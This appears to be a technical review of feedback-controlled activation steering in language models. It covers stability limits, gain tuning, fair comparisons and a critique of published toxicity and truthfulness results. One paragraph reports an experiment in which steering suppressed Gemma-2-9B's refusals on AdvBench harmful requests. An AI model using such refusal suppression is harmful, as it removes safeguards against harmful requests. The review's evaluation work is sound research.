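Even κi = 1 causes saturation at realistic noise levels. CLABS standardises its signal, so an unsteered signal has a standard deviation of about 1. In the one-line model with φ = 0.8, this implies a noise variance of 0.36. If the noise is normally distributed, the formula would give a probability below 0 or above 1 at almost 40% of tokens. The share is probably higher at CLABS's published gains, about 60% by the estimate in the previous section.

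The stability proof assumes that the probability never reaches its limits of 0 and 1. In CLABS it often does, and the proof doesn't cover those cases. Eshraghi and colleagues say that calibrating to the budget keeps the probability away from its limits, but calibration fixes only the average, which can be 0.5 even if the probability is always 0 or 1.

Saturation can't make the signal grow without bound in this model, because steering every token raises the average signal by at most g/(1 − φ), or 2.5 in the example, whatever the gains are. But saturation does weaken the response to large errors, so the remaining errors can be larger than the formula predicts.

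The memory in CLABS, a leaky average, makes the controller react less to single tokens while giving the same long-run correction. The remaining error depends on the gains only through the sum κp + κi, so a proportional gain of 1.4 without any memory would leave the same errors of 0.11 and 0.33. But the probability would then jump by 1.4 per unit of new error instead of 0.6.

### Delayed and nonlinear responses

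In the one-line model, steering a token has its full direct effect on the next reading, and only a fraction φ of the signal carries over from each token to the next. Attention gives a real model a much longer memory, so a steered word can change the subject of a sentence several tokens later.

Delays lower the maximum gain at which a loop is stable. With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and only a proportional term, the loop is stable for κp below 3.6. If steering took four tokens longer to affect the signal than the model assumes, the limit would fall to about 0.9, because each correction would arrive after the error had changed and the controller would keep adding corrections in the meantime. A proportional gain of 1.0, as in CLABS, would then be too high for these values of φ and g. One can measure the delay by steering a single token and recording the effect on the signal at each of the next ten or twenty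 tokens.

The model also treats g as a constant, but the corrections that Eshraghi and colleagues apply after each steering step make the same vector move some tokens much further than others.

Nguyen and colleagues treat the nonlinear part of each layer as a disturbance and argue that the stability result still holds as long as the disturbance stays bounded. But the disturbance grows with the error, so they have to assume that errors are bounded in order to prove it. Suppose a corrected layer turns an error e into 0.5e + 0.1e². An initial error of 4 becomes 3.6 and keeps shrinking, but an initial error of 6 becomes 6.6 and keeps growing, even though the linear part has the same gain in both cases. A stability claim for nonlinear layers should therefore include a limit on the initial error.

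### What gain sweeps found

Nguyen and colleagues tested many combinations of gains for PID Steering on Gemma-2-2B, scoring the outputs with a toxicity classifier and a language-model judge. As the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, toxicity fell sharply and then levelled off. High integral gains sometimes worsened the results, especially without a proportional term, but a small derivative gain prevented this.

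When Kp is 1, their stability condition limits the integral gain to between −0.1355 and 0.1355, though only positive values make sense. At this Kp, the proportional term alone would remove the whole error in the linear model, so q is 0 and the limit is 1/M, which means M is about 7.4. From the same analysis, they derive the integral gain with the fastest convergence, (1 − q)²/(4M). Here it is about 0.034, reasonably close to the point where toxicity levelled off.

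The condition explains the rest of the sweep less well. With M at 7.4, it requires a proportional gain between about 0.86 and 1.14, yet low or moderate integral gains still worked at Kp = 0. The condition assumes the largest stretching in any direction at any layer, which the errors may never undergo. The model's 26 layers may also be too few for a slowly growing error to become large.

The sweep measured toxicity but not fluency, and a higher integral gain could reduce toxicity simply by lengthening the vectors, which could also make the text worse. Toxicity stopped falling once the gain reached 0.05, but the sweep doesn't establish which gain is best.

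There is little evidence that the derivative term helps. For Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues set the integral gain to its theoretically fastest value, 0.056, and measured how often steering suppressed refusals. Adding a derivative gain of 0.01 raised the score from 76.61 to 78.53. The test used 104 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, so the increase amounts to about two requests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to reduced overshoot, but it could also be chance.

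To keep the amount of steering constant across their sweep of κp and κi, Eshraghi and colleagues recalibrated every combination to the same budget. They recorded toxicity, perplexity and the variety of word pairs. With recalibration, the sweep can show whether a gain improves the choice of tokens; without it, gains that simply steer more could also look better.

### An order for tuning

Tuning one gain at a time makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause. Nguyen and colleagues follow this approach in their analysis and acknowledge that it can miss better combinations. For a controller that acts once per token, a reasonable order is:

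1. Estimate the response. Steer randomly chosen tokens in calibration texts, and fit φ and g to the readings that follow. Because coin flips ignore the text, the difference between readings after steered and unsteered tokens is due to steering. Each text needs its own natural level in the fit, or lasting differences between texts will make φ look too high. If g is close to zero, the controller needs another signal or layer, not higher gains.
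2. Raise the proportional gain from zero with the other gains off. In the one-line model, κp = φ/g cancels the carried-over error in a single token. That is 1.6 in the example, and starting at a quarter of this value leaves room for delays and for errors in the estimates.
3. Add an integral term if a lasting error remains and the command is not already at its limit. Use a leaky average, or a plain sum that freezes at the limits.
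4. Add a derivative term only if the signal still overshoots after a reduction in the integral gain. If two successive readings contain unrelated noise, their difference has twice the noise variance of either one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a small enough derivative gain preserves the stability of a loop that is already stable, but their proof doesn't give a value that is easy to calculate.

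The same sequence of steps works for a controller that acts across layers, with Jacobians in place of φ and g. At each step, one should generate long answers with ordinary random sampling and plot both the signal and the command.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The signal jumps above and below its target at alternate tokens | Total gain too high | Lower the proportional or integral gain |
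| The signal moves in slow waves | Integral gain too high, or a delayed response | Lower the integral gain, then the proportional gain |
| Steering continues long after the signal has passed its target | Windup | Freeze the sum at the limits |
| A constant error remains while the command is within its limits | Gains too low, or a leaky average | Raise the integral gain |
| A constant error remains while the command is at its limit | Target out of reach | Use a stronger vector or a lower target |
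| The command switches between its limits | Gains too high for the noise | Lower the gains or average the readings |
| The signal is on target but the text is poor | Target or vector unsuitable | Lower the target or rebuild the vector |

The stability conditions don't measure text quality, so a loop can satisfy all of them while the model produces nonsense. Before setting up the loop, Eshraghi and colleagues set the steering vector's strength to the largest value that keeps the calibration texts fluent. The controller then sets only how often the vector is applied. But a strength that keeps the text fluent when applied to scattered tokens may not do so over a long run of tokens, and the controller steers long runs whenever the error persists. The fluency check therefore has to include prompts on which the controller steers nearly every token.

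## Testing whether feedback beats a fixed vector

A well-tuned feedback controller usually differs from a fixed vector in more ways than measuring activations as the model runs. It may also use a better direction, make larger corrections or act at more layers, and any of these could explain a better result. A fair test therefore starts with the fixed vector and changes one thing at a time.

### From a fixed vector to a model-based controller

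For a controller that acts across layers, the sequence is:

| Method | Correction at each layer | New ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Average error on unsteered calibration prompts | – |
| Sequentially calibrated vector | Average error with earlier corrections in place | Effects of earlier corrections |
| Live error | Error measured on the current prompt | Live measurement |
| Live error with memory | Present error plus errors from earlier layers | Integral term |
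| Model-based direction | Live error times a direction computed from the Jacobians | Model of the layers |

All five methods need the same target. If the fixed vector closes the average gap to the wanted examples but the live controller's target is 1.5 times as far away, the live controller may do better only because it steers harder.

Comparing the sequentially calibrated vector with the live error isolates the effect of live measurement. In the earlier linear examples, the two methods steer equally hard on average when their gains are equal, and differ only in how they distribute the steering across prompts. Real layers are not linear, so a tester should also run the live controller with its corrections replaced by their averages from calibration prompts.

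A model-based direction can also work without live measurement, so it helps to test both directions with averaged errors and with live ones. Suppose switching to the model-based direction lowers toxicity from 1.0% to 0.4% with averaged errors and from 0.9% to 0.3% with live ones. The change of direction then accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the reduction, and live measurement for 0.1. Someone who tested only the fixed vector and the full controller would see toxicity fall from 1.0% to 0.3% and might credit the whole reduction to feedback.

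Published tests cover parts of this sequence. The toxicity experiment by Nguyen and colleagues includes fixed vectors, sequential calibration and memory across layers, all without live measurement. The equal-budget test by Eshraghi and colleagues separates the effects of live measurement and memory between tokens. It provides strong evidence for live measurement but only weak evidence for memory. Skifstad and colleagues add a model-based direction.

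### Equal conditions

The methods should steer the same layers and token positions, and their directions should come from the same example texts. They should also get the same number of trial settings, because a longer search has more chances of a lucky result. Suppose a method has 20 settings, each with a true toxicity rate of 0.3%. In a test of 1,000 texts, each setting has about a 5% chance of producing no toxic text, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. The final scores should therefore come from prompts that were not used for tuning.

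Comparing methods with low toxicity rates also requires many texts. A tester needs about 23,000 texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.7% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. If the prompts provoke more toxicity and the rates are 14% and 10%, about 1,000 texts per method are enough.

Almost any method can reduce toxicity further by steering harder, so methods should be compared at equal text quality, by running each one at several strengths and comparing settings with similar quality scores. Testers need both perplexity and Dist-2, the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, and preferably human readers as well, because either score alone can mislead. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B with S-PID, perplexity fell from 7.65 to 6.66, which looks like an improvement, but Dist-2 fell from 0.77 to 0.61, so the text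 had become more repetitive. On Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID raised Dist-2 from 0.67 to 0.84 while perplexity rose from 9 to 376, which suggests the text was varied but incoherent.

When methods choose which tokens to steer, a tester can compare them with each steering the same share of tokens, as Eshraghi and colleagues did. If the controllers vary the strength of steering, the total size of the corrections has to match too, because one method may make much larger corrections at each token.

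### Toxicity in the largest comparison

Skifstad and colleagues ran their methods and several older ones on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, five times each. The models generated up to 100 tokens per prompt, and the researchers counted the toxic continuations using a RoBERTa classifier. Every method that learns from contrasting examples used the same two sets of prompts, one with toxicity scores of at most 0.1 and the other with scores of at least 0.8. PID-AcT is the version of PID Steering that builds on Mean-AcT.

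The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 (8.95) | 5.14 (6.74) | 3.26 (8.30) |
| Activation addition | 1.10 (11.42) | 0.56 (12.56) | 0.16 (10.81) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.72 (7.92) | 3.64 (10.03) |
| PID-AcT (averaged error) | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.70 (7.59) | 3.52 (8.99) |
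| S-PID (live error) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.60 (8.17) |
| A-LQR (live error, model-based direction) | 0.18 (12.26) | 0.12 (8.35) | 0.12 (9.01) |

Using live errors instead of averaged ones made almost no difference to toxicity on two of these models. On Gemma-2-2B, 43 of 5,000 texts were toxic with PID-AcT and 40 with S-PID. On Llama-3-8B, the counts were 35 and 33. S-PID had higher perplexity on both models, so it might have done worse than PID-AcT at equal text quality.

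Qwen-2.5-14B produced 176 toxic texts with PID-AcT and 30 with S-PID. PID-AcT and Mean-AcT had no visible effect on this model, but activation addition, which also adds fixed vectors, nearly eliminated toxic text. On Llama-3.2-1B, Mean-AcT cut toxicity to 0.18%, but Dist-2 fell from 0.65 to 0.30 and perplexity rose from 9 to 32. Mean-AcT was too weak on Qwen-2.5-14B and too strong on Llama-3.2-1B, which suggests that its strength was poorly tuned. The same may be true of PID-AcT, so S-PID's large lead on Qwen-2.5-14B is weak evidence for live measurement.

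Even with good tuning, this step would not isolate the effect being tested. PID-AcT steers towards the average activation of the wanted examples, while S-PID steers towards a projection scaled by λ. S-PID also corrects only along v̂, but the integral term in PID-AcT can change the direction of the correction.

A-LQR produced fewer toxic texts than S-PID, with 9 instead of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, 6 instead of 33 on Llama-3-8B and 6 instead of 30 on Qwen-2.5-14B. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, A-LQR had higher perplexity on all three models, so part of the reduction may come from stronger steering. A-LQR also adds the model of the layers and removes S-PID's memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Testing S-PID with only its proportional term would separate the two effects.

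Skifstad and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the settings. In the text, they say they tuned every method for low toxicity and diverse wording, and used perplexity only as a blind check. In the results caption, they say they report the greatest toxicity reduction that kept perplexity "within an acceptable margin of the base model". They don't specify the margin, but it can't have been strict for S-PID, whose perplexity was 192 on Llama-3.2-1B and 376 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

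### How large is the reduction?

According to the paper's text, A-LQR reduced toxic output by a factor of about 30 to over 50. But the factors range from 17 to 43 in the main results, and from 5 (Llama-3.1-70B) to 110 (Llama-3.2-1B) in the full results, which cover eight models.

Such ratios are unstable because they divide by very small counts. A rate of 0.12% is about one text in 1,000, or six across all five runs. If the texts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.04% to 0.26%. The true factor for Llama-3-8B could therefore be from about 20 to more than 100. The factor of 110 for Llama-3.2-1B is based on two toxic texts.

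The choice of classifier adds more uncertainty. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the language-model judge labeled several times as many texts toxic as the RoBERTa classifier. Skifstad and colleagues scored toxicity with only the classifier, so a second judge might find considerably more than one toxic text in 1,000.

With directions built from RealToxicityPrompts, A-LQR also reduced toxicity when models continued comments from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The share of toxic continuations fell from 7.18% to 0.24% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.92% to 0.58% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Perplexity rose moderately, for example from 17.2 to 19.5 on Qwen-2.5-3B. This test compares A-LQR only with the unsteered models, so it shows that the directions transfer to another dataset but not whether feedback helped.

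### How strong was the fixed vector?

On Qwen-2.5-14B, 0.16% of texts (eight) were still toxic with activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, and 0.12% (six) with A-LQR, which uses feedback. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 79.4% to 61.2% with activation addition, but only to 78.5% with A-LQR. This looks like good evidence that feedback protects a model's other abilities.

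But the loss may have little to do with the vector. Skifstad and colleagues also used activation addition to make models more truthful, and in that experiment Qwen-2.5-14B scored 61.0% on MMLU. For each of the six models they steered this way, the MMLU scores in the two experiments differ by at most 1.2 points, although one vector was for toxicity and the other for truthfulness. On Gemma-2-9B, activation addition barely reduced toxicity, from 4.26% to 4.10%, yet MMLU fell by almost 15 points. A likely explanation is how they applied the vectors, for example at which positions in the multiple-choice prompts.

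Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result with activation addition. MMLU stayed within 0.2 points of the unsteered score on both of their models, but toxicity hardly changed. Contrastive activation addition, their better fixed-vector method, cut toxicity on Gemma2-2B by about 70% and lowered MMLU by 1.4 points. Skifstad and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so their results probably understate how well a good fixed vector can work.

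### A-LQR and S-PID at similar toxicity

Skifstad and colleagues also ran S-PID and A-LQR at several values of λ, this time only on highly toxic prompts. Without steering, 31% to 44% of the continuations were toxic. At λ = 1, 1% to 7% were toxic with S-PID and 7% to 13% with A-LQR. Equal λ doesn't mean equal steering (see the section on live corrections), so comparing settings that left similar amounts of toxic text is more informative.

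| | S-PID: toxic (%) | S-PID: Dist-2 | A-LQR: toxic (%) | A-LQR: Dist-2 | No steering: Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.7 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

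A-LQR did better on the Llama and Qwen models, where its text was more varied at equal or lower toxicity, while S-PID did better on both Gemma models. Which method does better can also depend on the strength of steering. With milder steering on Llama-3.2-1B, both methods left about 7% of texts toxic, but S-PID's text was more varied, with a Dist-2 of 0.60 compared with 0.54 for A-LQR.

The model of the layers therefore seems to help on some networks, but less consistently than the main results suggest. The sweep has no perplexity scores or error ranges, so some of these differences may be noise, and a high Dist-2 score could again come from nonsense text.

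The sweep also suggests that S-PID's λ may have been too low in the main test. On Gemma-2-2B, S-PID left 0.4% of continuations toxic in the sweep, even though the prompts were highly toxic, compared with 0.80% for random prompts in the main test. The two experiments differed in some details, but a higher λ would probably have narrowed A-LQR's lead on this model.

### Why the two groups disagree about PID Steering

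Nguyen and colleagues found less toxicity in Gemma-2-2B with PID-AcT (0.51%) than with sequential Mean-AcT (0.68%). When Skifstad and colleagues re-ran the test, toxicity was higher with PID-AcT (0.86 ± 0.36%) than with Mean-AcT (0.50 ± 0.24%).

Neither difference is convincing alone. If the ± values are standard deviations over runs, each difference is a little under two standard errors. But the two results differ from each other by about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 70 cases. Differences between the experiments probably contributed to the gap.

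One such difference is how the models generated text. Skifstad and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, and penalised repetition. Unsteered Gemma text had a Mistral-7B perplexity of 8.95 in their experiment and 6.68 in the original, so the texts or the scoring must have differed even before steering. The versions of Mean-AcT may also differ. Nguyen and colleagues list results with and without sequential calibration, while Skifstad and colleagues list one result without labelling it as either.

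Differences in steering strength could explain the reversal, even if neither method is really better. In both experiments on Gemma, whichever method produced less toxic text also had higher perplexity. PID-AcT may have steered harder than Mean-AcT in the original experiment and more gently in the re-run. Running both methods at several strengths with the same generation settings would test this.

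In the re-run on Llama-3-8B, toxicity was almost equal (0.70% for PID-AcT and 0.72% for Mean-AcT), and perplexity was slightly lower for PID-AcT. The integral and derivative terms may give a small benefit, but the two experiments don't establish one.

### Truthfulness and its cost

Skifstad and colleagues also tested the methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two language models trained as judges rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The combined score multiplies the two rates, so a model can't score well by declining to answer. The directions came from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They may partly reflect what counts as true in that dataset, which is one reason Skifstad and colleagues also tested the methods on MMLU.

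For Qwen-2.5-14B, the results were:

| | Combined score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| PID-AcT | 53.3 | 80.2 |
| S-PID | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| ODESteer | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| A-LQR | 76.3 | 71.7 |

A-LQR raised the combined score by 23 points and lowered MMLU by 7, while S-PID raised the score by 8 and lowered MMLU by 3. Both gained about three points of truthfulness for every point of MMLU they lost, so A-LQR's larger gain may come mostly from stronger steering. On Qwen-2.5-32B, S-PID had the better ratio, gaining 23 points for a loss of 3.6, while A-LQR gained 29 for a loss of 7.4.

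ODESteer gained 18 points on Qwen-2.5-14B with almost no loss on MMLU. *ODESteer* (Zhao, 2026) reports a 5.7% improvement on TruthfulQA over earlier steering methods. The method estimates how much more typical an activation is of wanted examples than of unwanted ones, then moves the activation in several steps. Each step depends on the current activation, so ODESteer is closed loop by the change-the-prompt test. The strongest alternative to A-LQR on Qwen-2.5-14B therefore also uses live measurement, and comparing the two can't isolate the effect of measurement. ODESteer's MMLU loss was larger on Llama-3-8B, at 5 points, while A-LQR lost none there and had a slightly higher combined score.

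The truthfulness results could support live measurement better than the toxicity results do. S-PID scored higher than PID-AcT on all six models that Skifstad and colleagues tested with both, with the largest gap, 15.5 points, on Gemma-2-9B. However, the preprint appears to contain copying errors. PID-AcT's combined score, the two scores that make it up and all their error ranges are identical on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which is very unlikely for two different models. Linear-AcT's scores and error ranges also match exactly across these two models.

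The PID-AcT score is 58.07 for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If that score belongs to Gemma-2-2B, S-PID gained only 0.2 points on that model. If it belongs to Llama-3-8B, S-PID gained 4.9 points there. In either case, the gain on the other model is unknown. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT also have the same truth and informativeness rates on Qwen-2.5-14B. The product of these rates is 53.7, which matches the combined score for Linear-AcT but not the 55.8 given for Mean-AcT.

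These errors concern the older methods and don't affect A-LQR's own scores, but they make its lead less certain. The abstract of the ICML version by Skifstad and colleagues still says that A-LQR surpasses baseline steering methods, but no longer calls the results state of the art.

### Newer models, prompting and fine-tuning

All eight models in the toxicity comparison date from 2024, and the texts are at most 100 tokens long. Current models often write much longer answers and also work as agents, calling tools and responding to the results. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) points out that people calibrate activation addition almost entirely in single-turn chat, although they increasingly use the steered models as agents.

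A change of setting like this would test live measurement better than random prompts from the calibration dataset. Suppose that, before steering, projections fall short of the target by an average of 4 in chat and 7 in agent tasks. A fixed addition of 4 then leaves an average error of 3 in agent tasks, while a live controller with a gain of one removes the whole error. The larger correction helps only if the lower projection reflects less of the desired behaviour. If long tool outputs lower the projection for some unrelated reason, the fixed vector adds the right amount and the controller adds too much. The test therefore has to measure the agent's behaviour as well as its projections.

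Steering should also be tested against simpler ways to change a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning. Skifstad and colleagues describe fine-tuning as effective but slow, limited by its training data, and liable to harm unrelated tasks. A-LQR can also harm unrelated tasks, as it lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's MMLU score by 7 points. Their tables don't include a fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether A-LQR does less harm than fine-tuning. A fair comparison would fine-tune each model on the same contrasting examples and measure toxicity, perplexity and MMLU in the same way.

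Prompting needs no access to activations and takes fewer resources than the other alternatives. Their toxicity tests also leave it out, perhaps because base models follow instructions poorly. Other experiments that include prompting have mixed results. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered models towards fear, the judges slightly preferred the prompted answers to the steered ones. On two robot-control models, a reduced version of A-LQR handled changes to the camera, the gripper and image noise better than prompting did. Neither experiment separates the effect of feedback from that of steering in general.

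A further test could combine prompting with each kind of steering. If a prompt raises the projection from 2 to 6 and the target is 8, a feedback controller with a gain of one reduces its correction from 6 to 2. A fixed vector of 6 would push the projection to 12. Feedback might therefore prevent excessive steering when users write their own instructions, but a benchmark that uses unprompted base models can't test this.
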